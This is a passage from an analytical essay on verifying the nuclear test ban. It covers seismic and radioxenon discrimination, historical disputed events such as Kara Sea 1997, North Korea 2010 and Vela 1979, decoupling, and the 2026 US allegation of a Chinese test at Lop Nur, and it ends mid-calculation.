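*Improved classification of explosive moment tensors using elliptical distribution functions* (Hoggard, Scealy and Delbridge, 2024) presents a faster way to use moment tensors for screening. The method scales each tensor to the same overall size, so that only the type of source matters. Each event then becomes a point on a sphere in six-dimensional space, where explosions cluster in one region and earthquakes in another.

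Earlier methods modeled these clusters as round. Hoggard and colleagues found that they were elongated, so they fitted an elongated distribution to each. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate how likely a new point was to belong to either cluster. They tested the method on 140 known explosions and 1,149 earthquakes in the western United States. It correctly classified 99% of the explosions, up from 82%, and 98% of the earthquakes. It also identified all six North Korean tests, including some that earlier methods had missed.

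The method described in *End of nuclear secrecy?*, a press release from the Royal Astronomical Society, classifies events that stations have already recorded well enough to yield a moment tensor. This excludes the small or muffled tests a cheating state would prefer. The method does not detect tests, although the press release announced that underground tests were now "99% detectable".

The 99% comes from two misses in 140. *Seismic moment tensor classification using elliptical distribution functions on the hypersphere* identifies them as a 1983 nuclear test called Crowdie and a 2018 chemical explosion in a deep borehole. With so few misses to estimate from, the true miss rate could be as high as about 5%, even if future tests resemble these. Vipul Silwal, a seismologist outside the team, told Eos, a science magazine, that the researchers had to assume the events labelled as earthquakes were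 earthquakes. Hoggard said that the moment tensors can also contain errors.

### Why most alarms would still be false

Even a method that catches 99% of explosions raises mostly false alarms, because secret tests are so rare among earthquakes. At about 21 events a day above magnitude 4, analysts would have to screen roughly 7,665 a year. Suppose that all of them are earthquakes, that one state also carries out one secret test above that size, and that the method flags 99% of explosions and 1% of earthquakes. The expected number of false alarms is 7,665 × 0.01, or about 77. The chance that a flagged event is the test is

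0.99 / (0.99 + 76.65) ≈ 1.3%

The result depends on the assumptions. In the last row of this table, analysts have first discarded an illustrative 90% of the events because they were too deep or under the open ocean.

| Earthquakes screened in a year | Share wrongly flagged | False alarms | Chance that a flagged event is the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,665 (above magnitude 4) | 2%, as in the 2024 study | 153 | 0.6% |
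| 7,665 (above magnitude 4) | 1% | 77 | 1.3% |
| 76,650 (above magnitude 3) | 1% | 767 | 0.1% |
| 767 (above magnitude 4, after a first sort) | 1% | 8 | 11% |

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Suppose a P/S test catches 95% of explosions and wrongly flags 5% of earthquakes. If analysts apply it to the events in the last row, fewer than one false alarm a year remains, and the chance that an event flagged by both tests is an explosion rises to about 71%. In practice the mistakes overlap, because several tests can misclassify the same shallow thrust earthquake.

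Where an event occurs matters as much. At a test site with ten earthquakes a year nearby and the 1% false-alarm rate, a flagged event has a 91% chance of being a test if analysts reasonably expect one secret test there a year, but a 9% chance if they expect one in a hundred years. Two governments that trust the suspected state to different degrees can therefore apply the same method to the same record and reach opposite conclusions, without either making a mistake in seismology.

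### Classifiers that learn from examples

Machine-learning classifiers find their own distinguishing features in thousands of labelled records, and they do well on events similar to those they were trained on. Rathnayaka, Maguire and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Versus P/S Amplitude Ratios in Low-Yield Seismic Event Discrimination*, trained a neural network on earthquakes, mine blasts and other mining-related events around Kiruna in northern Sweden. The network told any two of these three types apart at least 90% of the time, an accuracy the P/S ratio did not reach.

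The accuracy of a neural network trained on American explosions and earthquakes fell below 90% at the Kiruna mine in Sweden. The rock there is different, and the mine fires a rapid series of charges 800 to 900 metres down, whereas the American explosions were single charges near the surface. The researchers could not tell which difference caused the drop. Either would be a problem for test-ban monitoring, since a secret test might take place in unfamiliar rock and in an unfamiliar way.

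Nuclear explosions are also scarce as training examples, and many come from the same few sites, so a network can learn to recognise a place instead of a kind of source. Barama and Kong (2025), in *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination*, guarded against this by doing the final evaluation on locations and tests that were not used for training. Accuracy was about 90%, and adding features that seismologists already knew to be useful improved it only slightly. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination*, had found that including P/S ratios helped a network perform better in new regions. *Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation*, a 2026 review, recommends testing every classifier on regions that were not in its training data, because random splits of a single region's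 data give optimistic results.

The mix of events in a test set can also make a classifier look better than it is. Kharita and colleagues sorted seismic records from the Pacific Northwest into earthquakes, explosions, surface events such as rockfalls, and noise with over 92% accuracy. Their main test set contained equal numbers of each, but 90% of the region's labelled records are earthquakes. A classifier that wrongly flagged even 8% of earthquakes as explosions would raise more than 600 false alarms a year on the world's events above magnitude 4. It could still usefully sort events for analysts to examine, but its output alone would be a poor basis for an accusation.

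### The Kara Sea, August 1997

On 16 August 1997, stations in northern Europe recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site. An explosion of roughly 160 tons in hard rock there would have produced the same magnitude. Russia was carrying out weapons-related experiments at the site that month, and the event's signals initially looked like those of an explosion. The American government spoke of "explosive characteristics" in a statement quoted by the Arms Control Association. Russia's atomic energy minister called the event an ordinary earthquake.

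The event's location was the first strong evidence that it was not a nuclear test. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, pointed out that every plausible estimate put it under the Kara Sea, in water about 400 metres deep. At a station in northern Finland, the P- and S-waves arrived eight seconds further apart than those from an earlier explosion at the test site, which put the source about 80 km farther from the station. A nuclear test under the seabed would have required a huge drilling operation, and nobody had seen one.

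Richards and Kim's argument from the P/S ratio was weaker. The nearest array in the monitoring network was out of operation, so they used the Finnish station, where the ratio was low, as in an earthquake. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* (1997), a Los Alamos study, found the same at frequencies above 4 Hz. But Richards and Kim had compared the event with an explosion of magnitude 5.6, and NORSAR's records of older Soviet tests showed that the P/S ratio rose with the size of the explosion, at least at lower frequencies. A small explosion might therefore also have had a low ratio. NORSAR and Russian seismologists found that a smaller event, which looked like an aftershock, had occurred at the same place four hours later, yet they still considered the source unresolved in 1998. NORSAR's *Observed Characteristics of Regional Seismic Phases and Implications for P/S Discrimination*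 (1999) added that the first event had occurred almost exactly on the minute, as a planned explosion might.

A panel convened by the CIA concluded in November 1997 that the event was not nuclear, but would not say whether it was an earthquake or an explosion, according to Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). The government took more than two months to reach that conclusion.

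The missing evidence came years later, from the event's depth. Johannes Schweitzer, who had signed NORSAR's 1998 verdict, re-examined the records of 23 stations with Brian Kennett. They could fix the depth, at about 20 km, only when they included both the P- and S-wave arrivals from Amderma, a station on the Russian coast some 300 km from the event. NORSAR's *Comparison of location procedures* (2002) concludes that the source was at least 10 km deep. The records also lacked the repeated pulses that the gas bubble from an underwater explosion produces as it swells and shrinks. The journal version, Schweitzer and Kennett's *Comparison of Location Procedures* (2007), calls the event most likely an earthquake, at a depth of 10 to 30 km.

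A larger event near Novaya Zemlya in 1986, of magnitude 4.3, had been easier to identify. Records from regional stations had not been enough, but distant stations recorded its P-waves clearly. The P-waves showed slip on a fault 24 km down, according to *The seismic disturbance on 1986 August 1 near Novaya Zemlya* (1989), and the mb:Ms test also indicated an earthquake. Distant stations did not detect the 1997 event.

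### Near Lop Nur, February 2022

The event of 27 February 2022 was much closer to a test site, about 25 km from the tunnels at Lop Nur in China. Its magnitude was 4.8, which an explosion of about 2.9 kilotons in hard rock would also have produced. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, compared its waves with those of past nuclear tests and earthquakes in the area, and found that they were more like those of the earthquakes.

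The moment tensor showed almost no change in volume. A double couple made up 72% of it, with one block moving up over the other, as in earlier earthquakes there. Earthquakes of this type can pass for explosions on other tests, so the depth was especially valuable. The moment tensor placed the source 20 to 25 km down, and echoes from the surface, recorded in Alaska, indicated a similar depth. The two events near Lop Nur in 2020 were far weaker, too weak for such distant stations to record these echoes clearly.

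## Showing that an explosion was nuclear

Seismic records can show that an event was an explosion, but not whether it was nuclear or chemical. In 1993 American scientists set off about a kiloton of chemical explosive 400 metres under Nevada to imitate a small nuclear test. To prove that an explosion was nuclear, investigators must find something that only a nuclear reaction produces.

Fission produces hundreds of radioactive isotopes. After an explosion in the air, most of them cling to dust, which the wind carries for thousands of kilometres. The National Research Council estimates that the monitoring network's particle samplers would have about a 97% chance of detecting a one-kiloton explosion in the atmosphere within 14 days. When an explosion is underground, the rock holds nearly all of this material. Xenon is the most useful exception because, as a noble gas, it reacts with almost nothing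 and can escape through cracks.

### Four kinds of xenon

Monitoring stations look for four radioactive forms of xenon, together called radioxenon. The letter m marks a nucleus that stays in an excited state for an unusually long time before releasing its extra energy. The last three columns are calculated from the half-lives and ignore any xenon that forms later from other fission products.

| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 3 days | Left after 14 days | Left after 55 days |
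|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9.1 hours | 0.4% | None | None |
| Xenon-133m | 2.2 days | 39% | 1% | None |
| Xenon-133 | 5.2 days | 67% | 16% | 0.07% |
| Xenon-131m | 11.8 days | 84% | 44% | 4% |

A Swedish-built system used at several stations draws in about a cubic metre of air an hour for 12 hours and passes it through charcoal, which holds the xenon. The machine then takes seven hours to purify the sample, leaving about one cubic centimetre of gas, and 11 hours to count its radioactive decays. It can detect xenon-133 at about 0.2 millibecquerels per cubic metre, or one decay every 83 minutes in each cubic metre of air.

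The treaty provides for xenon equipment at 40 of the 80 radionuclide stations. If a tenth of the xenon from a one-kiloton underground test escaped at once, 39 of those stations together would have about an 88% chance of detecting it within 14 days. With equipment at all 80, the chance would be close to 97%. Both figures assume a substantial leak, which a careful tester tries to prevent.

### Bomb, reactor or isotope plant

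Nuclear power stations also release xenon, but analysts can often tell the sources apart by comparing isotopes. Fuel stays in a power reactor for years, so the longer-lived isotopes have time to build up. An explosion creates its fission products in an instant, so the short-lived isotopes dominate at first. De Geer (2012), in *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010*, calculates that the activity of xenon-135 in a power reactor is 0.3 to 0.5 times that of xenon-133. In xenon fresh from a burst of uranium fission, the ratio can be as high as 1,640.

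That difference fades because the ratio halves about every ten hours. It falls from 1,640 to about 2 after four days, and a day later it is about 0.36, the same as in a reactor. Analysts therefore also use the ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-133, which is also higher after an explosion but falls more slowly.

Plants that make medical isotopes are harder to rule out. They irradiate uranium for only a few days, so their xenon is young too and can resemble a bomb's. According to the National Research Council, such sources produce detections in the most suspicious of the CTBTO's five categories a few times a year. Auer and Prior report that six producers have pledged since 2013 to cut their emissions and share data on them. But new plants add to the background xenon. The National Interest's *Did North Korea Conduct a Secret Nuclear Test in 2010?* warned that a reactor planned for Busan, South Korea,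 would have masked the xenon from North Korea's 2013 test.

### Following the plume

Analysts use weather models to work out where the xenon came from. Starting with the place and time of a sample, they run the recorded winds backwards. For each possible source, the model gives a dilution factor, which links the amount released to the amount detected:

concentration at the station = amount released × dilution factor

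De Geer's figures for one Japanese sample show how strongly the estimated release depends on the dilution factor. With a dilution of 10^-16 per cubic metre, the xenon-133 in the sample implied a release equal to that from about 2 tons of fission. With 10^-17 it implied 21 tons, and with 10^-18 about 210 tons.

Backtracking usually leaves a large area of possible sources, and the area changes with the assumed time of release. A seismic event at a known place and time narrows that area. Analysts can then run the model forwards from that place and check whether the plume should have reached the stations that detected xenon and missed those that did not.

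### What leaked from North Korea's tests

North Korea's first test, in 2006, was so small that some experts doubted it was nuclear until xenon measurements confirmed it. The network had no xenon equipment in East Asia at the time, but a station at Yellowknife in Canada recorded raised levels of xenon-133 consistent with a leak from the Korean peninsula. A mobile unit in South Korea found both xenon-133 and xenon-133m.

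North Korea's 2009 test was several times larger than its 2006 test, but nobody detected any xenon from it. De Geer did not find this surprising, since seismic estimates put the 2006 explosion about 200 metres down and the 2009 one about 550, and the North Koreans had learned from the first test's leak. Experts accepted the second test as nuclear because of its size and because the first test had been nuclear.

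After the test of 12 February 2013, the stations again found nothing for weeks. On 8 April, 55 days after the explosion, the station at Takasaki in Japan collected air containing xenon-131m and xenon-133. The ratio between them implied fission about 50 days earlier. The winds were consistent with a release in North Korea on 7 April. A station at Ussuriysk in Russia also detected xenon, but no organisation outside the CTBTO did.

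A test can therefore leak at once, much later or not detectably at all. The National Research Council estimates that at least half of underground tests of about a kiloton or more would immediately leak enough xenon for distant stations to detect, even if experienced testers carried them out. If the chance is exactly half, finding no xenon only halves the odds that an explosion was nuclear. Xenon is much easier to detect close to the site. De Geer estimates that two weeks after the 2009 test, air at the ground surface there could have held several thousand becquerels of xenon-133 per cubic metre, more than ten million times the minimum a station can detect.

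### The alleged test of May 2010

On 13 May 2010, a South Korean station at Geojin, about 10 km from the North Korean border, detected xenon-135 and xenon-133 in a ratio of about 4. Over the next ten days, Takasaki recorded xenon-133, a station on Okinawa recorded barium-140 and its decay product lanthanum-140, and Ussuriysk recorded lanthanum-140. No seismic network had reported an explosion.

De Geer, a Swedish nuclear physicist who had worked for the CTBTO, argued that North Korea had carried out a very small nuclear test. His case rests mainly on the barium. Barium is not a gas, and the filters held none of the iodine or tellurium that normally comes with it after a reactor accident or an explosion in the air, so it must have travelled as its parent, xenon-140. Xenon-140 has a half-life of 13.6 seconds, so it must have escaped within seconds of the fission, through something that held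 back everything except noble gases. The rock above an underground explosion would do that, and De Geer could find no kind of reactor fault that would.

The ratio of lanthanum-140 to barium-140 at Okinawa also dated the fission to 10 or 11 May, because lanthanum-140 builds up in fresh barium-140 for about a week. In *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010*, Wright (2013) modelled how the winds would have carried the material. De Geer thinks this work ruled out the alternatives.

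The xenon from Geojin was harder to explain by a single fresh explosion, which should have produced detectable xenon-133m. The samples contained none. De Geer proposed that old xenon-133 from an earlier test in the same chamber had diluted the new gas. He suggested that the earlier test took place on 15 April, the date North Korea had given for a supposed success with nuclear fusion. Many readers found two secret tests harder to believe than one. In 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015), De Geer called the idea "my biggest mistake from a credibility point of view", though he still thought it had been reasonable. By then he had a simpler explanation, which was that rock traps antimony and tellurium as the cavity cools. These would otherwise have decayed into xenon, and their loss changes the xenon ratios enough for one explosion to account for them.

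Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012) looked for the explosion by comparing seismic records from a station in north-eastern China with those of earlier tests, and found nothing on the proposed dates. They concluded that no explosion above about a ton had occurred near the test site on those days, unless the tester had muffled it. Three years later, Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen found a faint event at 00:08:45 UTC on 12 May, about nine minutes after the period the first team had searched. Its magnitude was 1.44, so its waves were about 300 times smaller than those of the 2006 test. Zhang and Wen placed it less than a kilometre from the 2009 test and called it a nuclear explosion of 2.9 tons.

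Two seismologists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed that the event was real but questioned whether it was nuclear. They had found a similar event at the test site on 6 June 2010, with no accompanying radioactivity.

A more direct challenge came in 2017 from *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*, by Kim, Richards and colleagues. They built a classifier from the P/S ratios of 12 earthquakes and 12 explosions, at frequencies from 6 to 9 Hz. It sorted all 24 correctly, with an estimated error rate of about 0.6%, and classified the May event as an earthquake. A version using only vertical ground motion gave the same answer when applied to the ratios Zhang and Wen had published from their own best station. The study also revised the event's location to between 4 and 10 km south-west of the 2009 test.

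The classifier's weakness was that Kim and colleagues had trained it at one station, which had no usable record of the May event, and applied it to others. When they trained a classifier on a different network and tried it on the first station's records, it mistook about half of the earthquakes for explosions. They attributed the errors to poor data and called their conclusion preliminary. *Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence* (2025) argued that explosions and earthquakes have to be told apart station by station. It used satellite images to check its reference explosions, placed the May event within 2 km of the 2009 test, and classified it as a small explosion.

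Even if the event was an explosion, its size is hard to reconcile with the radioactivity. De Geer cites an estimate that the later release of xenon-133 corresponded to about 20 tons of fission, but the seismic signal suggests only a ton or so, with an uncertainty of perhaps a factor of five. An explosion muffled in a cavity could account for both figures. But Kim and colleagues point out that such explosions normally have even higher P/S ratios than other explosions, and they found a low ratio for this event.

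The barium is better evidence of a test than the seismic event, and it would still need explaining if the event turned out to be an earthquake. A small underground nuclear explosion remains the best explanation for the barium, but there is no seismic record that most specialists accept as that explosion.

### Tests under water, in the air and in space

Sound travels through the deep ocean with little loss. It is slowest about a kilometre down, because the water above is warmer and the water below is under greater pressure. Sound waves bend towards this slow layer and stay in it, often without touching the surface or the seabed. Six of the network's hydroacoustic stations have underwater microphones in the layer, and the other five use seismometers on coasts to pick up the vibrations when the waves reach land. The stations can detect explosions of less than a ton in most of the open ocean.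 Sound alone cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear, but large chemical explosions at sea are rare, and a nuclear explosion would release a great deal of radioactivity.

Each infrasound station uses a group of 4 to 15 sensitive pressure gauges. When a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, the stations tracked the waves for three days as they travelled twice around the Earth. The National Research Council expected the complete network to detect a one-kiloton explosion over 90 to 95% of the Earth's surface. A station's detection range depends on high-altitude winds, so it changes with the seasons. Underground explosions can also produce infrasound by shaking the ground above them, and two stations recorded such waves from North Korea's 2013 test.

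A nuclear fireball in the air produces a double flash, which American satellites monitor for. The shock wave heats the air until it glows, then briefly hides the hotter fireball behind it. The light returns as the shock wave thins. Few natural events produce a similar pattern. Newer satellites can also detect an explosion's radio pulse independently of the flash, which gives a second check.

On 22 September 1979, the satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. A CIA-sponsored panel of scientists found the next month that the signals were consistent with a nuclear explosion (Burr and Cohen, 2016, *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*). A White House panel disagreed in 1980. The satellite's two light sensors should have given matching readings for a distant explosion, but their readings of the second flash did not match. The panel thought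 it more likely that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and that sunlight had reflected off the debris.

Wright and De Geer (2017), in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, argue that the mismatch came from an ageing satellite and that a meteoroid is much less likely than the panel assumed. De Geer and Wright (2018), in a paper of the same title, add evidence from underwater sound and from iodine-131 in Australian sheep. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so it must have come from recent fission. Together, these findings make a low-yield test more plausible than the flash alone did. But much of the modern case for a test in 1979, and for one in May 2010, comes from these same two researchers, and governments have never agreed on what happened in 1979.

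### Inspectors on the ground

Inspectors could settle some of these disputes by looking for radioactive gas at the site, but at least 30 of the 51 states on the CTBTO's Executive Council must first vote for an inspection.

Inspectors start with an area of up to 1,000 square km and narrow it down. They can fly over it, look for disturbed ground and set up seismometers to record aftershocks from the broken rock. Then they sample gas from the soil at the most suspicious places. They have up to 60 days and can request 70 more, but the council can stop them after a report due by day 25. To drill for radioactive rock, they need separate approval from a majority of the council and must first locate the explosion to within about 100 metres.

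Argon-37 may be the most useful target for inspectors. Neutrons from a nuclear explosion strike calcium in the surrounding rock and turn some of it into this gas, which a chemical explosion cannot do. Distant stations are not sensitive enough to measure it, but inspectors can look for it at the surface, where falls in air pressure draw gas up through cracks. Its half-life is 35 days, so about 5% remains after 150 days, compared with about 0.015% of the xenon-131m. The National Research Council judges that inspectors would probably detect radioactive noble gases from a one-kiloton test within those 150 days.

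The inspected state can close off up to 50 square km in total, in sites of up to 4 square km each. The council notes that closing sites could backfire, since it may show inspectors where to take samples. The vote is a more serious obstacle, because some experts doubt that 30 states would ever agree to an inspection, especially of a powerful country. The council still values the procedure as a deterrent and as a way for an innocent state to clear its name.

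No state can request an inspection until the treaty is in force. In May 2010, an inspection area centred on the 2009 test would have included both locations that seismologists later proposed. Argon-37 might have shown which side was right, but it has since decayed.

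## Muffled and masked tests, and the Lop Nur dispute

Detection thresholds for underground tests assume that the device is in close contact with hard rock and that the ground is otherwise fairly quiet. A state can try to hide a test by setting the device off in a large cavity, which weakens the signal, or by timing it so that waves from an earthquake or mine blast mask the signal. In February 2026 the United States accused China of using the cavity method at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. The public evidence is mostly one faint seismic signal.

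### Decoupling

An explosion in contact with rock crushes the rock around it, producing strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, the blast spreads out before it reaches the walls, so it puts less pressure on them. If the pressure is low enough, the walls flex and spring back instead of breaking, and much less energy leaves the site as seismic waves. Seismologists call this decoupling. The decoupling factor is the yield of the muffled explosion divided by the yield that would produce the same signal in contact with rock.

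The best measurement of decoupling comes from two nuclear tests in a Mississippi salt dome. In October 1964 the United States set off a 5.3-kiloton device called Salmon in solid salt, which left a cavity. In December 1966 it set off a 380-ton device called Sterling inside that cavity. Sterling's seismic waves were about as strong as those of a 5-ton explosion in solid salt, so the decoupling factor was about 70. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), citing the National Research Council's 2012 review, describes this as the highest factor on record. If the size of the waves is proportional to the yield, a factor of 70 lowers the magnitude by about 1.85 units.

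The council's estimate for hard rock is lower, at 20 to 40, which lowers the magnitude by 1.3 to 1.6 units. Kitov notes that chemical explosions in tunnel-shaped cavities have achieved factors of only about 5 to 10.

Decoupling raises the detection threshold by the same factor. Where the monitoring network can reliably detect a 90-ton explosion in contact with the rock, a factor of 20 to 40 would raise the threshold to between 1.8 and 3.6 kilotons. This assumes that decoupling works as well at those yields as the estimate implies.

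The tester also takes risks. Nobody can be sure of the decoupling factor before the explosion, and the council considered this uncertainty a serious technical problem. Kitov argues that vaporised material could also seep through cracks in hard rock and reveal a test too weak for seismometers to detect. Thick salt would contain the material better, so he suggests that analysts use their most sensitive methods on regions with large salt deposits.

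### Earthquakes and mine blasts as cover

Earthquakes may hide the seismic waves of small underground explosions, although a 2012 report concluded that they could not. Joshua Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested this with recordings from Nevada, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025). They scaled down the recorded waves of real explosions to imitate smaller ones, added them to earthquake records, and ran detectors that search for a known waveform. The detectors found a 1.7-ton explosion 97% of the time when the ground was quiet, but only 37% of the time when an earthquake occurred within 100 seconds and about 250 km of the explosion.

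The drop is large, but it applies only when the waves overlap. If a region has ten suitable earthquakes a day and each gives cover for 200 seconds, together they cover 2,000 of the day's 86,400 seconds, or 2.3%. The chance of detecting a test fired at a random moment falls only from 97% to about 95.6%. A tester who waited for an earthquake would gain more, but would have to fire within seconds of an event that nobody can predict. Other evidence, such as radioactive gas, could still reveal the test.

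Carmichael's team also found that earthquakes mask one another's signals. During a swarm, when many small earthquakes occur in quick succession, the detection rate for a small event fell from 92% to 16%. Lists of small earthquakes are therefore probably far from complete, which makes it harder to judge how unusual any one faint signal is.

A state could try to hide a small nuclear test by timing it to coincide with a blast at a large surface mine, since mine blasts, unlike earthquakes, can be scheduled. These mines set off many tons of chemical explosive at a time, but they usually fire the charges in sequence, a fraction of a second apart, to break the rock efficiently and limit the shaking. The resulting waves are weaker than those from a single charge of the same total size, and they often show a regular pattern. A nuclear explosion large enough to be useful might stand out as a single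 sharp pulse. Mine blasts probably cause more trouble by adding to the number of weak events that analysts have to explain than by hiding tests.

### Measuring the effect in Nevada

American scientists are comparing three chemical explosions in one tunnel complex at the Nevada National Security Site, a former US nuclear test site, to measure how much a cavity muffles an explosion in rock. Myers, Abbott and colleagues (2024) set out the plan for the series, called Physics Experiment 1, in *A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*. Each explosion uses a charge of about 13.6 tonnes. The first was in close contact with its surroundings, the second was to take place in a large chamber, and the third, planned for 2027, in a smaller one that should muffle it only partly. Since the charge and the type of rock stay the same, differences between the signals should come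 mainly from the chambers.

The first explosion, on 18 October 2023, was equivalent to 16.3 tons of TNT, according to the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions*. Seismometers recorded it at distances of at least 300 km. If the decoupling factor were 20 to 40, the same charge in the large chamber would produce a signal equivalent to that of an explosion of only 0.4 to 0.8 tons.

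The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American warheads, carried out a decoupled explosion in the same tunnel complex on 30 September 2026. It matches the second explosion in the plan. NNSA (2026) described a decoupled explosion as the kind of test the United States had determined China conducted at Lop Nur. The agency announced no measurements, so the experiment has not yet narrowed the range of possible yields for the Chinese event.

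The scientists are also studying gas by placing tracers in the explosive. They detected some of these tracers in the tunnel in the hours and days after the first explosion. A decoupled explosion should damage the surrounding rock less, so it may open fewer paths for gas to reach the surface. That would weaken Kitov's argument that leaking gas would reveal a muffled test. Other instruments record sound and electromagnetic signals, and Myers and colleagues want to find out whether a combination of measurements can show that an explosion took place in a cavity.

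The results will not transfer directly to China. The Nevada tunnel runs through tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash, while China's underground tests took place in granite and other rock. A chemical explosion is also cooler than a nuclear one and produces much more gas.

### The accusation and the denial

In August 2019 the US State Department reported that China had probably carried out several weapons-related tests or experiments the year before, but it did not allege a violation of the test ban. On 6 February 2026 DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests and had used decoupling to hide them (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He said that one test took place on 22 June 2020 and that China was preparing for tests with yields in the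 hundreds of tons.

Eleven days later his colleague Christopher Yeaw described the evidence, a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur recorded by a seismic station about 720 km away at Makanchi, Kazakhstan. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" (Brumfiel 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). He declined to give a yield or say whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic data.

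In Geneva on 23 February, Yeaw more cautiously called the event a "probable explosion". The Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that he based this on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes. He added that the signals indicated a single firing, unlike a typical mine blast.

China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. China's ambassador in Geneva said China had never violated the treaty. But according to *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026), China had still not commented on the seismic events themselves by April. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis by the German foreign-policy institute SWP, treats the lack of a convincing reply as a reason to take the charge seriously. This is a weak reason, because a government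 that is secretive about its test site might stay silent whether or not it had tested.

The CTBTO's statements caused some confusion. On 6 February, Robert Floyd said the network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question. On 17 February, he said it had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, found it unclear why the second statement had taken so long. Both statements can be true, because a network may record an event too weak to show the characteristics of a test.

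### Reading a faint signal

NORSAR, the Norwegian institute, found the signal independently. It reported that the P-waves were strong relative to the S-waves, as they might be in an explosion. But it warned that natural earthquakes can look similar, especially when only one good station has recorded them, and said it could neither confirm nor refute a nuclear test. Ben Dando, who heads NORSAR's verification work, told Brumfiel that the signal was weak and that a natural event remained possible.

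The P/S ratio fits the American account, since decoupled explosions normally have even higher ratios than other explosions. But the ratio also varies with the path and the size of the explosion, and the known Chinese tests were far larger. The ten tests of 1990 to 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5 (Dengler 2026, *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe*). Even the smallest produced waves about 140 times larger than those from a magnitude 2.75 event. Yeaw's comparison with past tests therefore needs more support than he has published.

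The February 2022 earthquake near the same site produced waves about 110 times larger, which is why Gibbons and colleagues could estimate its depth. No published analysis of the 2020 event gives a depth.

Kitov's software found 30 weak events in the region for 21 to 23 June, most of them probably industrial, and 12 of them were on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, as the alleged test did, although a planned nuclear test might well take place in working hours too. Kitov did not know the exact time of the alleged test and did not single out the signal at 09:18. His templates came from events since 2003, so they included none of China's nuclear tests, the last of which was in 1996. A search using records of those tests would be better suited to finding another explosion in the same tunnels.

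A small event near Lop Nur on the date DiNanno named could be a coincidence. Kitov searched an area of roughly 580,000 square km. If his ten events a day were spread evenly across it, about one every two days would fall within 100 km of the test site. The true figure is probably lower, because many of the events cluster around known industrial spots near two corners of the area. The significance of the match also depends on how American officials chose the date. A signal on 22 June would meaningfully support DiNanno's claim if intelligence had already pointed to that day, but the matching date adds nothing if analysts started from the signal and then looked for an explanation. The United States has not said which came first.

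Satellite images have done little to settle the dispute. Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant activity or change (*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*). But workers could have prepared a tunnel before March, and a small explosion deep inside a mountain might not disturb the surface. A test could also have taken place elsewhere on the large site.

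Rodgers and Bermudez also searched earthquake databases and found a magnitude 4.1 event that evening, about 200 km away. It appears to be the event that the CTBTO's bulletin lists at 10:38 UTC with a magnitude of 3.9. It happened 80 minutes after the alleged test and has no apparent connection to it.

### Where the two events were

The CTBTO placed the events near 40.65°N, 89.22°E and 41.08°N, 89.63°E. For comparison, the US Geological Survey put the epicentre of China's largest underground test, in May 1992, at about 41.60°N, 88.81°E.

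| Position | Distance from the 1992 test | Distance from the other event |
|---|---|---|
| 40.65°N, 89.22°E | about 110 km | about 59 km |
| 41.08°N, 89.63°E | about 90 km | about 59 km |

The tunnel area lies further west, so the distances from there are greater. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) puts both events more than 100 km from the former test site, but SWP places the epicentre beneath the test site and describes the events as two explosions. The CTBTO's data support neither statement.

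The coordinates do not rule out a test at Lop Nur either. The CTBTO gave them as approximate and published no margin of error, and NORSAR says that the location "cannot be tightly constrained". Both positions lie within about three degrees of the direction from the Makanchi station to the 1992 test, but 90 to 105 km farther away. If they rest mainly on data from that station, the distance is the part most likely to be wrong. Each second between the P- and S-waves corresponds to roughly 9 km, so an error of 10 to 12 seconds would be enough to shift the events from the test site to the published positions. An error that large would be surprising in a clear record, but it is more plausible in a faint one where the waves of two events 12 seconds apart overlap.

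To explain the second event under the American account, SWP suggests that the first signal was a muffled explosion and the second was the collapse of the cavity. A collapse should occur at the same place as the explosion, but the CTBTO's positions are 59 km apart, so this explanation also requires a large location error. It also fits poorly with successful decoupling, which works best when the cavity walls survive. A pair of small earthquakes would explain the 12-second gap just as easily.

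### How large an explosion it could have been

The council's hard-rock formula, mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, gives

log Y = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −2.27

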